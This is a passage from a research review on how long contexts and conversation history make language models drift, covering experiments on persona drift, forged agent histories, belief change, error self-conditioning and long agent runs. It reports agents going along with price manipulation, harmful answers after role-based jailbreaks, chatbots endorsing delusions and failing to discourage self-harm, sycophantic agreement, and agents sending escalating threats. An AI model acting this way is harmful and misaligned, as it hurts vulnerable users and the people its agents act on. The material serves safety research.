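Researchers can also test the effect of history by asking a whole series of questions with and without the transcript. *When AI Takes the Couch* reports 200 therapy-style and ordinary interviews with ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. The researchers asked each question after the full conversation so far in half of the interviews, and in a fresh chat in the other half. They also varied whether the interviewer was warm or neutral, which gave eight combinations with 25 interviews in each. Coders who didn't know which condition each interview came from counted themes such as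 punishment, shame and fear of replacement.

Over whole interviews, the history made little difference. The continuous and reset versions differed by 0.13 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.41). Presenting the interview as therapy had a clearer effect of 0.50 standard deviations. The chatbots already produced an average of 2.33 themes in their first answer.

Over the interview, the number of themes rose by 0.044 per question with the full history and fell by 0.037 per question in the fresh chats. The fresh chats had no history, so the fall must come from later questions drawing out fewer themes. After correcting for this, the history added 0.081 themes per question. If both trends continued from 2.33 themes, ten more questions would bring the number to about 2.8 with the history and 2.0 without it. The ratio between these roughly matches the ratio of about three quarters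 after the change of topic.

This is gradual drift, and comparing later answers with the first would have underestimated it. In the continuous interviews alone, the count rose by only 0.044, about half the effect of history, because the later questions lowered it. The effect also varied by system. After the topic changed, ChatGPT and Grok produced clearly more themes with the full history, while Gemini produced about as many with it as without it.

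In a further experiment, the researchers left the transcript in place and told the chatbots not to treat their earlier self-descriptions as real memories. The number of themes fell by 0.67 per answer. When the researchers instead contradicted the earlier account and offered a technical one, they detected no fall. The contradiction named several of the themes it was meant to remove, so it may have kept the chatbots using them.

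### Giving an agent someone else's history

Forged histories can also test whether a record of past misconduct makes an agent continue it. In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) placed Google's Gemma 3 12B in a simulated silver market based on a real court case. The model played a trader at Deutsche Bank, and a trader at another bank, UBS, repeatedly asked it for help moving the price. Margolin mainly measured how often the model traded in the direction UBS wanted across six such requests.

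In one experiment, Margolin inserted messages that the real Deutsche Bank trader had written and presented them as the agent's own:

| Inherited messages | Traded as UBS asked | Agreed in words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 15% |
| 1 | 10% | 13% |
| 15 | 17% | 39% |
| 45 | 12% | 36% |

The inherited messages more than doubled verbal agreement but had no clear effect on trades, so the chat alone would have suggested strong carryover. With ten simulated careers per condition, the experiment could have missed a 10-point difference in trading, so it is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one.

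Margolin then varied the history and the latest message separately. Each message from UBS either was neutral or stressed a loss, a gain, blame or credit. At saved points in the simulation, Margolin changed the latest message and recorded the probability that the agent would trade as UBS asked. This probability was 18.3% when both the history and the latest message were neutral. The last column below gives the additive model's prediction for the two changes together.

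| Emphasis | Only the request | Only the history | Both | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 29.7% | 43.5% | 46.0% | 59% |
| Blame | 26.6% | 44.5% | 54.3% | 56% |
| Gain | 24.6% | 41.1% | 40.5% | 50% |
| Credit | 25.9% | 33.5% | 36.3% | 44% |

The history had a larger effect than the latest message in every row, but it didn't make the agent more sensitive to that message. On average, changing the request added 8 points after a neutral history and only about 4 after a history with the same emphasis. The combined effect was below the additive prediction in all four rows, though only slightly for blame. Once UBS had stressed losses for weeks, one more mention of a loss may have had little further effect. The predictions use averages over different sets of careers, so small gaps from the results mean little.

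These histories included the agent's own replies. To test their effect, Margolin rewrote them in another set of careers and left the trades unchanged. Replacing each earlier refusal with a cooperative reply from another career raised the probability of going along by 3.5 points. Replacing every chat reply with a scripted agreement raised it by 14.6 points. The real trader's messages had no such effect on trades, which might mean the model gives more weight to text that resembles its own. But the two experiments also differed in how UBS worded its requests and how Margolin measured the outcome.

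Chance decisions early in a career may have similar consequences. Margolin also ran 25 careers of the simulation with Ministral 3 14B. Agents that went along with the first request went along with 21% of later requests, compared with 4% for agents that declined it. Careers with the same one of the five wordings started from identical inputs, so their first decisions differed only through random sampling. An early trade also changes the agent's holdings and the simulated price, so the later difference may reflect a new market position as well as a record of having agreed.

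## Drift in conversations without an attacker

Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't trying to change how it behaves. They want help with code or an essay, or they want to talk about a bad week. A model can still drift in these conversations. The drift lowers the threshold for erratic behavior if less provocation is then enough to cause it. Counting bad replies is a poor way to detect this change, because many turns may pass without one. Researchers have therefore looked for measures they can take after any reply, such as the model's activations or its answers to a fixed set of questions.

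### The Assistant Axis

A model trained on a huge body of text can write in the voice of almost any character. Developers then train it to play one of them, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in the activations of three open models (Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B) that measures how close a model is to that character.

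They started with a list of 275 roles, including editor, jester, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts telling the model to play it. The model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. An AI judge rated how fully the model had taken on the role in each reply, and they dropped the replies in which it hadn't done so at all. They averaged the activations over the remaining replies to get a vector for the role, or two vectors if the model played it fully in some replies and only partly in others.

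Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, then gave the main difference between these vectors. In all three models, the leading direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their activations fell almost at the consultants' end. The analysis used no information about which roles resembled the assistant, so this suggests that closeness to the assistant is the main way characters differ inside these models.

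For their experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction that closely matches this one:

axis = average activation as the default assistant − average of the role vectors

A reply's position on the axis is the projection of its average activation onto that axis, and a higher position means a more assistant-like reply. Steering along the axis also changed the models' behavior. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to invent human names and life stories, and a stronger push often produced mystical, theatrical prose.

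### Which conversations cause drift

Lu and colleagues had another model play the user in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophical discussion about AI. They ran 100 conversations of each kind, up to 15 turns long, and repeated the experiment with three different models as the user.

The position moved slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed in the assistant's usual range. It moved much further away in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This happened with all three models and all three simulated users, so it doesn't depend on one unusual pairing of model and user.

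The researchers also found that the model's replies tended to stay assistant-like after users requested a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit. Replies tended to be much less assistant-like after users pressed the model to reflect on its own nature, asked what its experiences are like, asked for writing in a particular voice, or disclosed something painful.

Simulated users may press a point longer than people would, and none of the three tested models was a frontier model. A position far from the assistant persona isn't a fault in itself, since the user may have asked for role-play. It lowers the threshold for erratic behavior only if it makes a bad reply to the next message more likely.

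### From position to harmful answers

To test this, Lu and colleagues used two-turn conversations. The first turn combined one of the 275 roles with one of ten unrelated questions, giving 2,750 openings. The second turn asked a harmful question from a set of 440, which was the same for every opening.

The further the model's first reply was from the assistant, the more often it gave a harmful answer on the second turn. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, depending on the model, so this distance accounts for roughly 15 to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between openings. Openings that left the model near the assistant very rarely led to harmful answers.

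This experiment comes close to testing for a lowered threshold, because the researchers placed the same final messages after different histories and measured the model's internal state before the cue arrived. But they didn't arrange the harmful questions by strength, so the experiment can't show how far any threshold moved.

The cause is also uncertain because the role instruction was still in the context on the second turn. An instruction to play a demon could move the activations and separately lead to a harmful answer. The activations for angels and demons were about equally far from those for the assistant, yet the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant may make a harmful character possible without determining which character the model plays.

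Steering gives better evidence that position itself matters. In a separate test, jailbreaks that assigned the model a character produced harmful replies 65 to 89% of the time. Steering the model toward the assistant persona significantly reduced this rate without changing the text in the context.

### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues found that a message predicts the model's position better than it predicts the change in position. If drift accumulated, the reverse should be true, because each message would move the model from where the conversation had already taken it.

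The researchers converted 15,000 user messages per model into vectors that represent their meaning and used these to predict the position of the model's next reply. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply.

A model whose position depended only on the latest message and chance could produce a similar pattern without any slow accumulation inside the model. Suppose the latest message explains 65% of the variation in position, and the effects of neighboring messages have a correlation of 0.5. The latest message would then explain only about 12% of the variation in the change in position from one reply to the next, because that change also depends on the previous message and on chance in both replies.

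But the regression doesn't settle the matter, because earlier turns influence what the user writes next. One of the messages that preceded drift began "You're still hedging", which makes sense only if the model has hedged before. A user may also become more emotional because of the model's earlier replies. In both cases the history affects the model through the user's next message, and the regression attributes the whole effect to that message.

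The analysis could also miss accumulation if every turn moved the model by the same small step, whatever the user wrote. The message then couldn't predict the change, but it might still predict the model's position, because late messages tend to differ from early ones. The messages also came from all four kinds of conversation, so part of the high R² may reflect the difference between talking about code and talking about grief.

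A researcher could separate these explanations by sending the user's message from turn 15 as the first message in a new chat. If the reply's position were the same as in the original conversation, the earlier turns would have affected the original reply only by leading the user to write that message.

### How ordinary questions brought the assistant back

Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the study, describes these models as only "loosely tethered" to the assistant character, but a model can also return to it. In one conversation, Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it moved away from the assistant character as it began to answer unethical requests. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, moved it back.

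After enough practical questions, Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. The original instruction was still in the context, so the newer turns must have offset some of its effect.

The recovery was incomplete. Without a jailbreak, the three models gave harmful answers to only 0.5 to 4.5% of the harmful questions in the test set. The final request also differed from the earlier ones, and Qwen might have refused it more readily at any point. Still, even a partial recovery is hard to reconcile with a model that gets steadily closer to breaking down with each turn.

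### Long coding sessions

The coding conversations in these simulations lasted at most 15 turns and stayed on topic. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied much longer sessions donated by programmers. They copied a session at several points, announced a change of subject, and asked the model unrelated questions, such as which programming language it preferred. They compared its answers with those it gave after placeholder text with the same length and turn structure.

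A model that says it has no preferences after placeholder text might choose Python and defend the choice after a real session. An AI judge scored how well each reply matched the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. In tests with one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real text than after the placeholder text.

In a larger test on 57 sessions, the difference appeared by the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then declined slightly. Shuffled sessions and unrelated ones had a similar effect. The model seems to respond quickly to the kind of text in its context, with no sign of gradual degradation.

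The size of the effect is uncertain. When Ding and colleagues used five AI judges, some found a positive average effect and others a negative one. In a September 2026 extension of the tests, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.20 points, GPT-6 hardly shifted, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell in between. Having a favorite programming language is a mild departure from normal behavior, so these scores are weak evidence about safety.

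### When internal "factuality" flips

An activation direction can also change its meaning during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, using a direction for factuality in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model yes-or-no questions with an answer already filled in and recorded its activations at the word "Yes" or "No". They then used logistic regression, which learns to sort cases into two groups, to find the direction that best separated true answers from false ones.

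If φ is the regression's score for an answer, the summary measure over a set of questions is

margin = Σ [φ(true answer) − φ(false answer)]

A positive margin means that the true answers lie further toward the "factual" end, and a negative one means that the false answers do.

Such a direction might only track which answer fits the context. The first version reversed when the user declared an "opposite day" and the context included a few reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained the regression on normal and opposite-day contexts together, so the direction had to mark true answers in both.

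They then replayed two conversations that Gemma hadn't written. In one, a chatbot discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras, which some traditions regard as energy centers in the body, and ended by calling itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general science questions but turned negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

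| Questions | Correct in a fresh chat | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | 0% |

The change was concentrated on the topic and, after the chakra conversation, on what kind of thing the model is, whereas a general loss of accuracy would have affected every row.

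Lampinen and colleagues think this is best understood as role-play. On this reading, the model represents what counts as true for the character it is playing, while the knowledge behind its normal answers remains intact. This explains why a replayed script worked about as well as a conversation with Gemma itself, since both transcripts present the assistant as a character who holds those views.

Two other tests support this reading. In the first, a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth with the speaker, which would be strange if the model's underlying knowledge were changing. In the second, the model was only the author of a story. An explicit science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious model with Gemma's name had somewhat more.

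Role-play also makes rapid recovery possible. The researchers extended the chakra conversation by one exchange, in which the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin moved substantially back toward the true answers, although it didn't become positive again.

The flip was clear in the 27B and 12B models, but the 4B model changed little, perhaps because it is worse at using its context. The study covered few conversations. The researchers also took the main measurements after an answer had been filled in, so those measurements don't show that the flip causes wrong answers.

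These results also complicate other research on drift. Steering Gemma along a related direction made it more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras in a fresh chat, but less likely to after the chakra conversation. The Assistant Axis could have a similar problem, since Lu and colleagues derived it from answers to single questions. However, activation capping, a defense that keeps the model's position on the axis within its normal range, still improved replies late in their conversations, so the axis seems to keep at least part of its meaning.

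### Beliefs and actions after debate or reading

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked a model for its position on a question, gave it something to do, and asked again to measure any change. They also gave it tasks in which its actions, such as choosing a vegan restaurant, implied a position.

In one experiment, two models debated moral dilemmas and whether to answer certain safety-related requests. In another, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing before answering survey questions. The table gives the share of positions that changed.

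| Model | Stated position, after debate | Action, after debate | Stated position, after reading | Action, after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% | 13.5% | 10.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 40.0% | 18.4% | 17.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% | 6.7% | 15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% | 12.2% | 9.1% |

Grok 4, which the researchers tested only on reading and web research, changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading. The debate and reading figures aren't directly comparable because the questions were different. Some answers would probably change if the researchers asked the same question twice with no reading in between. But reading generally moved stated positions toward the politics of the text, which chance alone wouldn't do.

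Models' stated positions and actions didn't always change together. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its actions more often than its stated positions after a debate, while GPT-5 did the reverse. When one model tried to persuade another over ten rounds, stated positions changed early and then settled, but actions kept changing as the conversation grew longer. Someone who tested only stated positions would have concluded too soon that the drift was over.

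Geng and colleagues also tested whether particular facts in the reading caused the changes by blanking out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a smaller set of conservative texts, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions whether it read the full text or a version with the 200 closest sentences removed. The overall viewpoint of the text seems to matter more than the passages about the question, as the Bayesian account of many-shot examples would also suggest.

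### A model of drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, proposed a simple equation for drift that settles at a stable level:

D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + noise − correction

D(t) is the amount of drift at turn t, and g is the average change in drift per turn without an intervention such as a reminder of the original goal. Drift levels off if g is positive when D is low and negative when D is high.

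Suppose drift D grows by g(D) = 0.5 × (10 − D) each turn, with no noise or correction. Starting from zero, it goes to 5, 7.5 and 8.75, and approaches 10. A correction of 1 every turn lowers that limit to 8. If drift works this way, reminders have to be repeated to keep it down, because it climbs back toward 10 once the corrections stop.

The researchers measured D by comparing the model's next-token probabilities with those of GPT-4.1 on the same history. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and larger the more they differ. In one task, small open models had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while the user increasingly asked for an informal one. In another, the models played customers in simulated shopping and airline conversations.

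Divergence fluctuated over the turns without building up. In the customer task, reminders at turns 4 and 7 reduced average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised an AI judge's ratings from under 3 to over 3.3 out of 5. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated final divergence for Llama-3.1-70B was slightly higher with reminders.

The evidence for a force that pulls drift back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues plotted the change in D against its current value and found a negative slope, meaning that high values tended to fall. But this would happen even if D were drawn independently at each turn around the same average, because an unusually high draw is usually followed by a lower one. Such draws would give an expected slope of −1 and an R² of 0.5. Llama-3.1-70B without reminders had a slope of −1.049 and an R² of 0.494. The data are good evidence against steady growth over eight turns, but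 they don't show that anything restores the model after a disturbance.

One fitted slope, −2.444 for Llama-3.1-8B with reminders, contradicts the idea of a stable level, because under the equation each deviation would reverse direction and grow by 44% at the next turn. The slope probably reflects noise in a short series, but it shows that eight turns can establish little.

The choice of reference also hides some drift. The reference model, GPT-4.1, received the same conversation history as the tested model, plus the original goal. If that history changed both models in the same way, D would stay the same.

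### Settling far from normal

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) followed conversations between two models for 20 turns. When both speakers were copies of the same model, the conversations started out alike, then moved toward a style characteristic of that model. Repeated runs ended similarly. When neither copy had to argue for a side, their opinions leveled off instead of becoming steadily more extreme.

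Ko and Geiping call these end points "attractor-like", but their main measure is weak evidence that different models' end points are separate. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's own end points, and the result can't fall below one even if the two sets are identical. The repeated runs are more convincing, though they don't show what would happen after turn 20.

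Drift can also level off at behavior that a user would call bizarre. As Ko and Geiping recount, Anthropic reported in 2025 that over 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

### When drift runs away

Whether drift levels off depends on how much of it returns at the next turn. A simple version of the equation above is

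x(t+1) = k x(t) + u

where x is the drift in log-odds, u is the new push at each turn, and k is the share of existing drift that carries over. If k is below 1, drift approaches u / (1 − k). With u = 1, this is 2 when k is 0.5 and 10 when k is 0.9. If k is 1.1, drift reaches 57 after 20 turns and keeps growing. The probability of the behavior can't exceed 100%, so in practice the model would end up showing it almost every time.

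The value of k depends partly on how the user reacts. Suppose the model alone carries over 0.7 of its drift from one turn to the next. With a user who doesn't respond to the drift, it levels off at 3.3. If the user adopts the model's new tone and adds another 0.4, k becomes 1.1 and drift keeps growing. The same model can therefore be stable with one user and unstable with another. Dongre and colleagues kept the other party's replies fixed in the customer task, which removed this feedback.

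Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, estimated such feedback from 390,447 messages between chatbots and 19 people. They found the participants through media contacts and a support group for people who felt harmed by chatbots. An AI classifier marked each message that endorsed a delusion. In the statistical model, each marked message raises the log-odds that later messages will too, and this effect fades at a constant rate. Its half-life is the number of later turns it takes to fall by half.

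| Influence | Strength | Half-life in turns | Average effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

The user's messages had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's own messages had the largest average effect, because their influence lasted long enough for the effects of several messages to add up.

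In a rough calculation with these average values, if the user never endorses a delusion, the chatbot's rate of delusional replies settles at about 10%, even after a long run of them. If the user endorses one in every message, the rate climbs to about 95%. The chatbot's tendency to repeat itself is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the user's messages.

These are correlations over time, and a shared topic could produce some of them. A long discussion of a supposed conspiracy will contain many delusional messages from both sides even if neither influences the other. The same objection applies to the carryover test by Simhi and colleagues, since similar neighboring questions could produce similar replies. To settle the question, Mehta and colleagues would have had to deliberately draw people into delusions, which would be unethical.

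Feedback can occur even when the user is rational. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who updates beliefs perfectly according to Bayes' rule. A chatbot that tended to agree with this user could still lead them into false certainty. The effect remained when the chatbot couldn't invent false claims, and also when the user knew it might be flattering them.

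Researchers can vary a conversation's history without putting anyone at risk by replaying real transcripts. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with excerpts from the conversations of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages before the same final messages raised the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%, an increase of about 0.5 in log-odds.

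Some effects of the longer history remained after the researchers adjusted for how often the assistant had already shown the same behavior. Every extra 100 messages was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in delusional replies and 6 points in replies that encouraged a personal relationship. The longer history had no clear effect on flattery or on helping with harm. The extra messages came from the same troubled conversations, so the test doesn't separate the effect of their content from the effect of the number of messages. The new replies were also never added to the transcript, so the test measures how a model responds to a conversation that has already gone wrong, and that the model may never have produced itself.

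## Context length, attention and the model's own mistakes

Researchers test the effect of length alone, which *DelusionEval* couldn't show, by adding text that doesn't push the model toward the behavior they are measuring, such as random words or pages from a novel. If long contexts generally lowered the threshold for erratic behavior, this padding should make such behavior more likely in most models. A real conversation also accumulates the model's own mistakes, and their effect is easy to confuse with the effect of length.

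### How attention thins out

Attention weights always add up to one, so each new token takes some weight from the others. Suppose one token carries an instruction and competes with 10 other tokens that have the same score. Its weight is

1 / (1 + 10) = 9.1%

With 1,000 other tokens, the weight is 1 / 1,001, or 0.1%, so the same instruction contributes about 90 times less to the weighted average. This effect is called attention dilution.

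Scores are rarely equal in practice, because training teaches a model to give relevant tokens higher ones. If the instruction's score is higher than the others by s, its weight against N other tokens is

eˢ / (eˢ + N)

With s = 5, the weight is 94% against 10 tokens and 13% against 1,000. Raising s to 9.6 would bring the weight against 1,000 tokens back to 94%, so a fairly small rise in the score can offset a hundredfold increase in length. Models also run many versions of the attention step in parallel, called attention heads, and some can specialize in finding instructions. Dilution makes long contexts harder to use, but training can counteract it.

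Safety training is stored in the weights, so padding can't dilute it directly. But padding can dilute a safety instruction in the system prompt, which might make a harmful answer more likely. It can also dilute the harmful request itself, which might make the model less likely to refuse but also less able to do what the user asked.

### When the system prompt loses its hold

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long a system prompt keeps its effect. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At every round, the researchers replaced the incoming message with a test question and used a short program to check whether the answer still followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, Llama 2 70B followed its prompt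 less and less as the rounds went on. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%.

Llama 2 also gradually adopted the other chatbot's instruction, even though that instruction never appeared in Llama 2's own context. Dilution alone can't explain this. The model must have picked up the behavior from the other chatbot's messages, as would be expected from in-context learning.

The researchers also tracked how much attention one head in the smaller Llama 2 7B gave to the system prompt. The prompt's share stayed nearly level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If attention were spread evenly over all tokens, the share would shrink with each new token, whoever wrote it. Li and colleagues suggest that the model's own words stay close to the system prompt in the model's internal space, while the other speaker's messages add new directions that compete with it.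 Llama 2 70B followed the prompt better when they forced it to give the prompt more attention, so attention is probably part of the cause. However, the model also did worse on a test of general knowledge.

Both models are several generations old. Later models use the start of a long context much better, at least for simple tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words and their numbers in the opening message. At each turn the model had to look up one word's number and add it to a running total. Models with more than 200 billion weights were still almost perfect at turn 100, provided the earlier turns contained no mistakes. This task is easier than following a system prompt about style, because every message reminds the model to use the list.

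### Padding an agent's task

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested how context length affects AI agents, which are models that use tools, such as a search engine, to carry out tasks in several steps. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools and both harmful tasks, such as spreading disinformation, and harmless ones. They chose the easiest version, which gives step-by-step instructions, so that a failure would be more likely to come from the padding added to lengthen the context than from the difficulty of the task.

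They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task description. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the description.

| Model | Success on harmless tasks | Refusal of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Fell from 80% to 40% | Rose from about 5% to about 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell to zero | Fell from about 80% to 40% or less |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell by 10 points | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's length limit |
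| GPT-5 | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, not tested further | Stayed very high up to 150,000 tokens |

The paper's abstract gives Grok's final refusal rate as about 10%, which conflicts with the results section's report that the rate halved. Either way, Grok's refusal rate fell, by between 1.8 and 3.6 in log-odds, while GPT-4.1-nano's rose by about 2.5.

If length lowered the threshold for harmful behavior, models would refuse less and complete more harmful tasks, while their performance on harmless tasks stayed about the same. Grok refused less, but its success rate on harmful tasks also fell sharply between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A model that can no longer carry out any task may fail to refuse because it has lost track of the request. GPT-4.1-nano refused more, but it also failed three harmless tasks for every two it completed, so its refusals may have had little to do with recognizing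 danger. Its refusals also didn't rise steadily with length, since it refused less often with 800,000 tokens of padding than with 200,000, even as its ability kept falling.

DeepSeek came closest to showing a lowered threshold. Its scores on harmful tasks rose somewhat with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, as it refused slightly less often, but near its context length limit the scores returned to about where they had started.

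The results also don't fit simple dilution, which would reduce the task's weight equally whether the padding came before or after the task description. The same number of tokens did more damage when placed after it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that models handle instructions worse when a long stretch of text comes between the instructions and the point where the model has to act. GPT-4.1-nano did best when the padding was fiction, worse when it was random tokens, and worst when it described other tasks, which could be confused with the real one.

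Some refusals came only after the agent had used a tool, and long contexts made these late refusals a larger share of all refusals, especially in Grok. Late refusals count as safe in a refusal rate, even though the agent may already have done part of the harm. The test also can't distinguish the models' own refusals from those caused by filters at the companies that provided access to the models.

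### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. The user named one word per turn, and the model had to keep a running total of the numbers. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but by turn 15 even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main test, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

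A long task is hard even if accuracy never falls. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of getting t steps right in a row is pᵗ. At 99% per step, that chance drops to 50% after 69 steps. But Qwen3-32B reached 50% much sooner, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation continued. Accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes.

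To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version of the history had the same number of turns and nearly the same length. If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer is correct, length is the likely cause. If accuracy falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the mistakes themselves must also be lowering it.

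Each answer was scored only on whether the model had added the right number to the previous total, so a correct addition to a wrong total still counted as correct.

Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further as the researchers added mistakes to that history. They attribute this further drop to self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier mistakes. Self-conditioning is a form of carryover, and this experiment tests carryover more directly than the refusal experiments do because the researchers chose the earlier answers themselves. The setup also resembles a many-shot jailbreak in which the examples show an assistant making arithmetic mistakes.

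Larger models were better at handling long contexts, but no better at handling earlier mistakes. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. One possible reason is that larger models are better at continuing whatever pattern the context contains, including a pattern of wrong answers.

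Each new mistake becomes part of the history, so errors can feed back in the same way as drift. If a model makes mistakes in 2% of turns after a clean history, and each percentage point of errors in the history adds half a point to the error rate, the rate settles at 4%. If each point adds 0.9 points, it settles at 20%, even if the model's underlying ability at addition hasn't declined.

Reasoning before answering removed the effect in the Qwen3 models trained to do this. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers, which may explain why those answers did no harm. The training may also have geared the models more toward getting the right result than toward continuing the text. Prompting an ordinary model to work step by step didn't remove the effect,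 and neither did telling it to check its previous total.

Reasoning may protect a model less well in a conversation about a user's marriage than in arithmetic, because the conversation has no single right answer that the model can work out afresh at each turn.

### Which part of a long task fails

A model can fail at a long task because it forgets something, misreads the latest message or loses a number it has to carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated these failures in a task of 400 easy steps. At each step, Qwen3-8B received a record with a short code and two numbers. It had to write down how many records it had seen so far, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of the code and sum.

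Over 20 runs, the counter was never wrong in 8,000 steps. Errors in copying and adding didn't clearly become more common, although the data can't rule out a moderate rise. But the chance of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model failed to recognize some codes it had seen 150 or 300 steps earlier, and it increasingly reported new codes as duplicates. It didn't get worse at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. A long context therefore mainly hurt the part of the task that depended on finding distant information.

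Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each message and removed it before the next step. The counter failed in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A quarter of the way through the task, the block made the context only 14% longer. Without the block, the counter had kept working to step 400 in a much longer context, so total length can't explain the failure. Inserting text between the model's last count and its next one disrupted the counter far more than hundreds of ordinary steps did. Four kinds of inserted text all broke the counter, including a repetition of the rules. A further experiment didn't settle whether their content or their format was responsible.

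In another test, Serval raised the counter in one of the model's own earlier answers by 10. In all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. It still added one correctly each time, so this isn't self-conditioning as Sinha and colleagues measured it. A simple count of wrong answers doesn't distinguish between a model copying an old mistake forward and an old mistake making new ones more likely.

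Stating the correct count before each message corrected the counter within one or two steps. When the context contained irrelevant text, no run with this reminder had a counter error, compared with 15 of 20 without it and 19 of 20 with neutral text of the same length. The reminder improved accuracy even though it made the context slightly longer, which again shows that content can matter more than length. These results come from one small model that answered without reasoning first, and the reminder came from a program that always had the correct count.

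### Breakdowns in long agent runs

The strangest behavior in long contexts comes from agents that run for days of simulated time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models manage a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. A run could last 2,000 messages and typically processed about 25 million tokens, but at each step the model received only the most recent 30,000.

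Every model had runs that went wrong, and many started with the same small error. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that day, before the goods had arrived. When this failed, the agent treated it as a crisis, where a person would have waited or checked again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed, found that it was still paying the daily fee, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku believed that a supplier had cheated it and sent increasingly extreme legal threats, eventually giving the supplier one second to pay.

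In these runs, a small cue seems to have had a large effect. The agent's own messages probably kept the crisis going, since each new threat followed a record full of earlier ones. However, Backlund and Petersson didn't replay the failed delivery in a fresh context, so their results don't show that the earlier history had lowered the threshold. Some models may have handled that error badly whenever it occurred. Recovery was rare, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did recover. It gave up on the business and wrote despairing text for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and started selling again.

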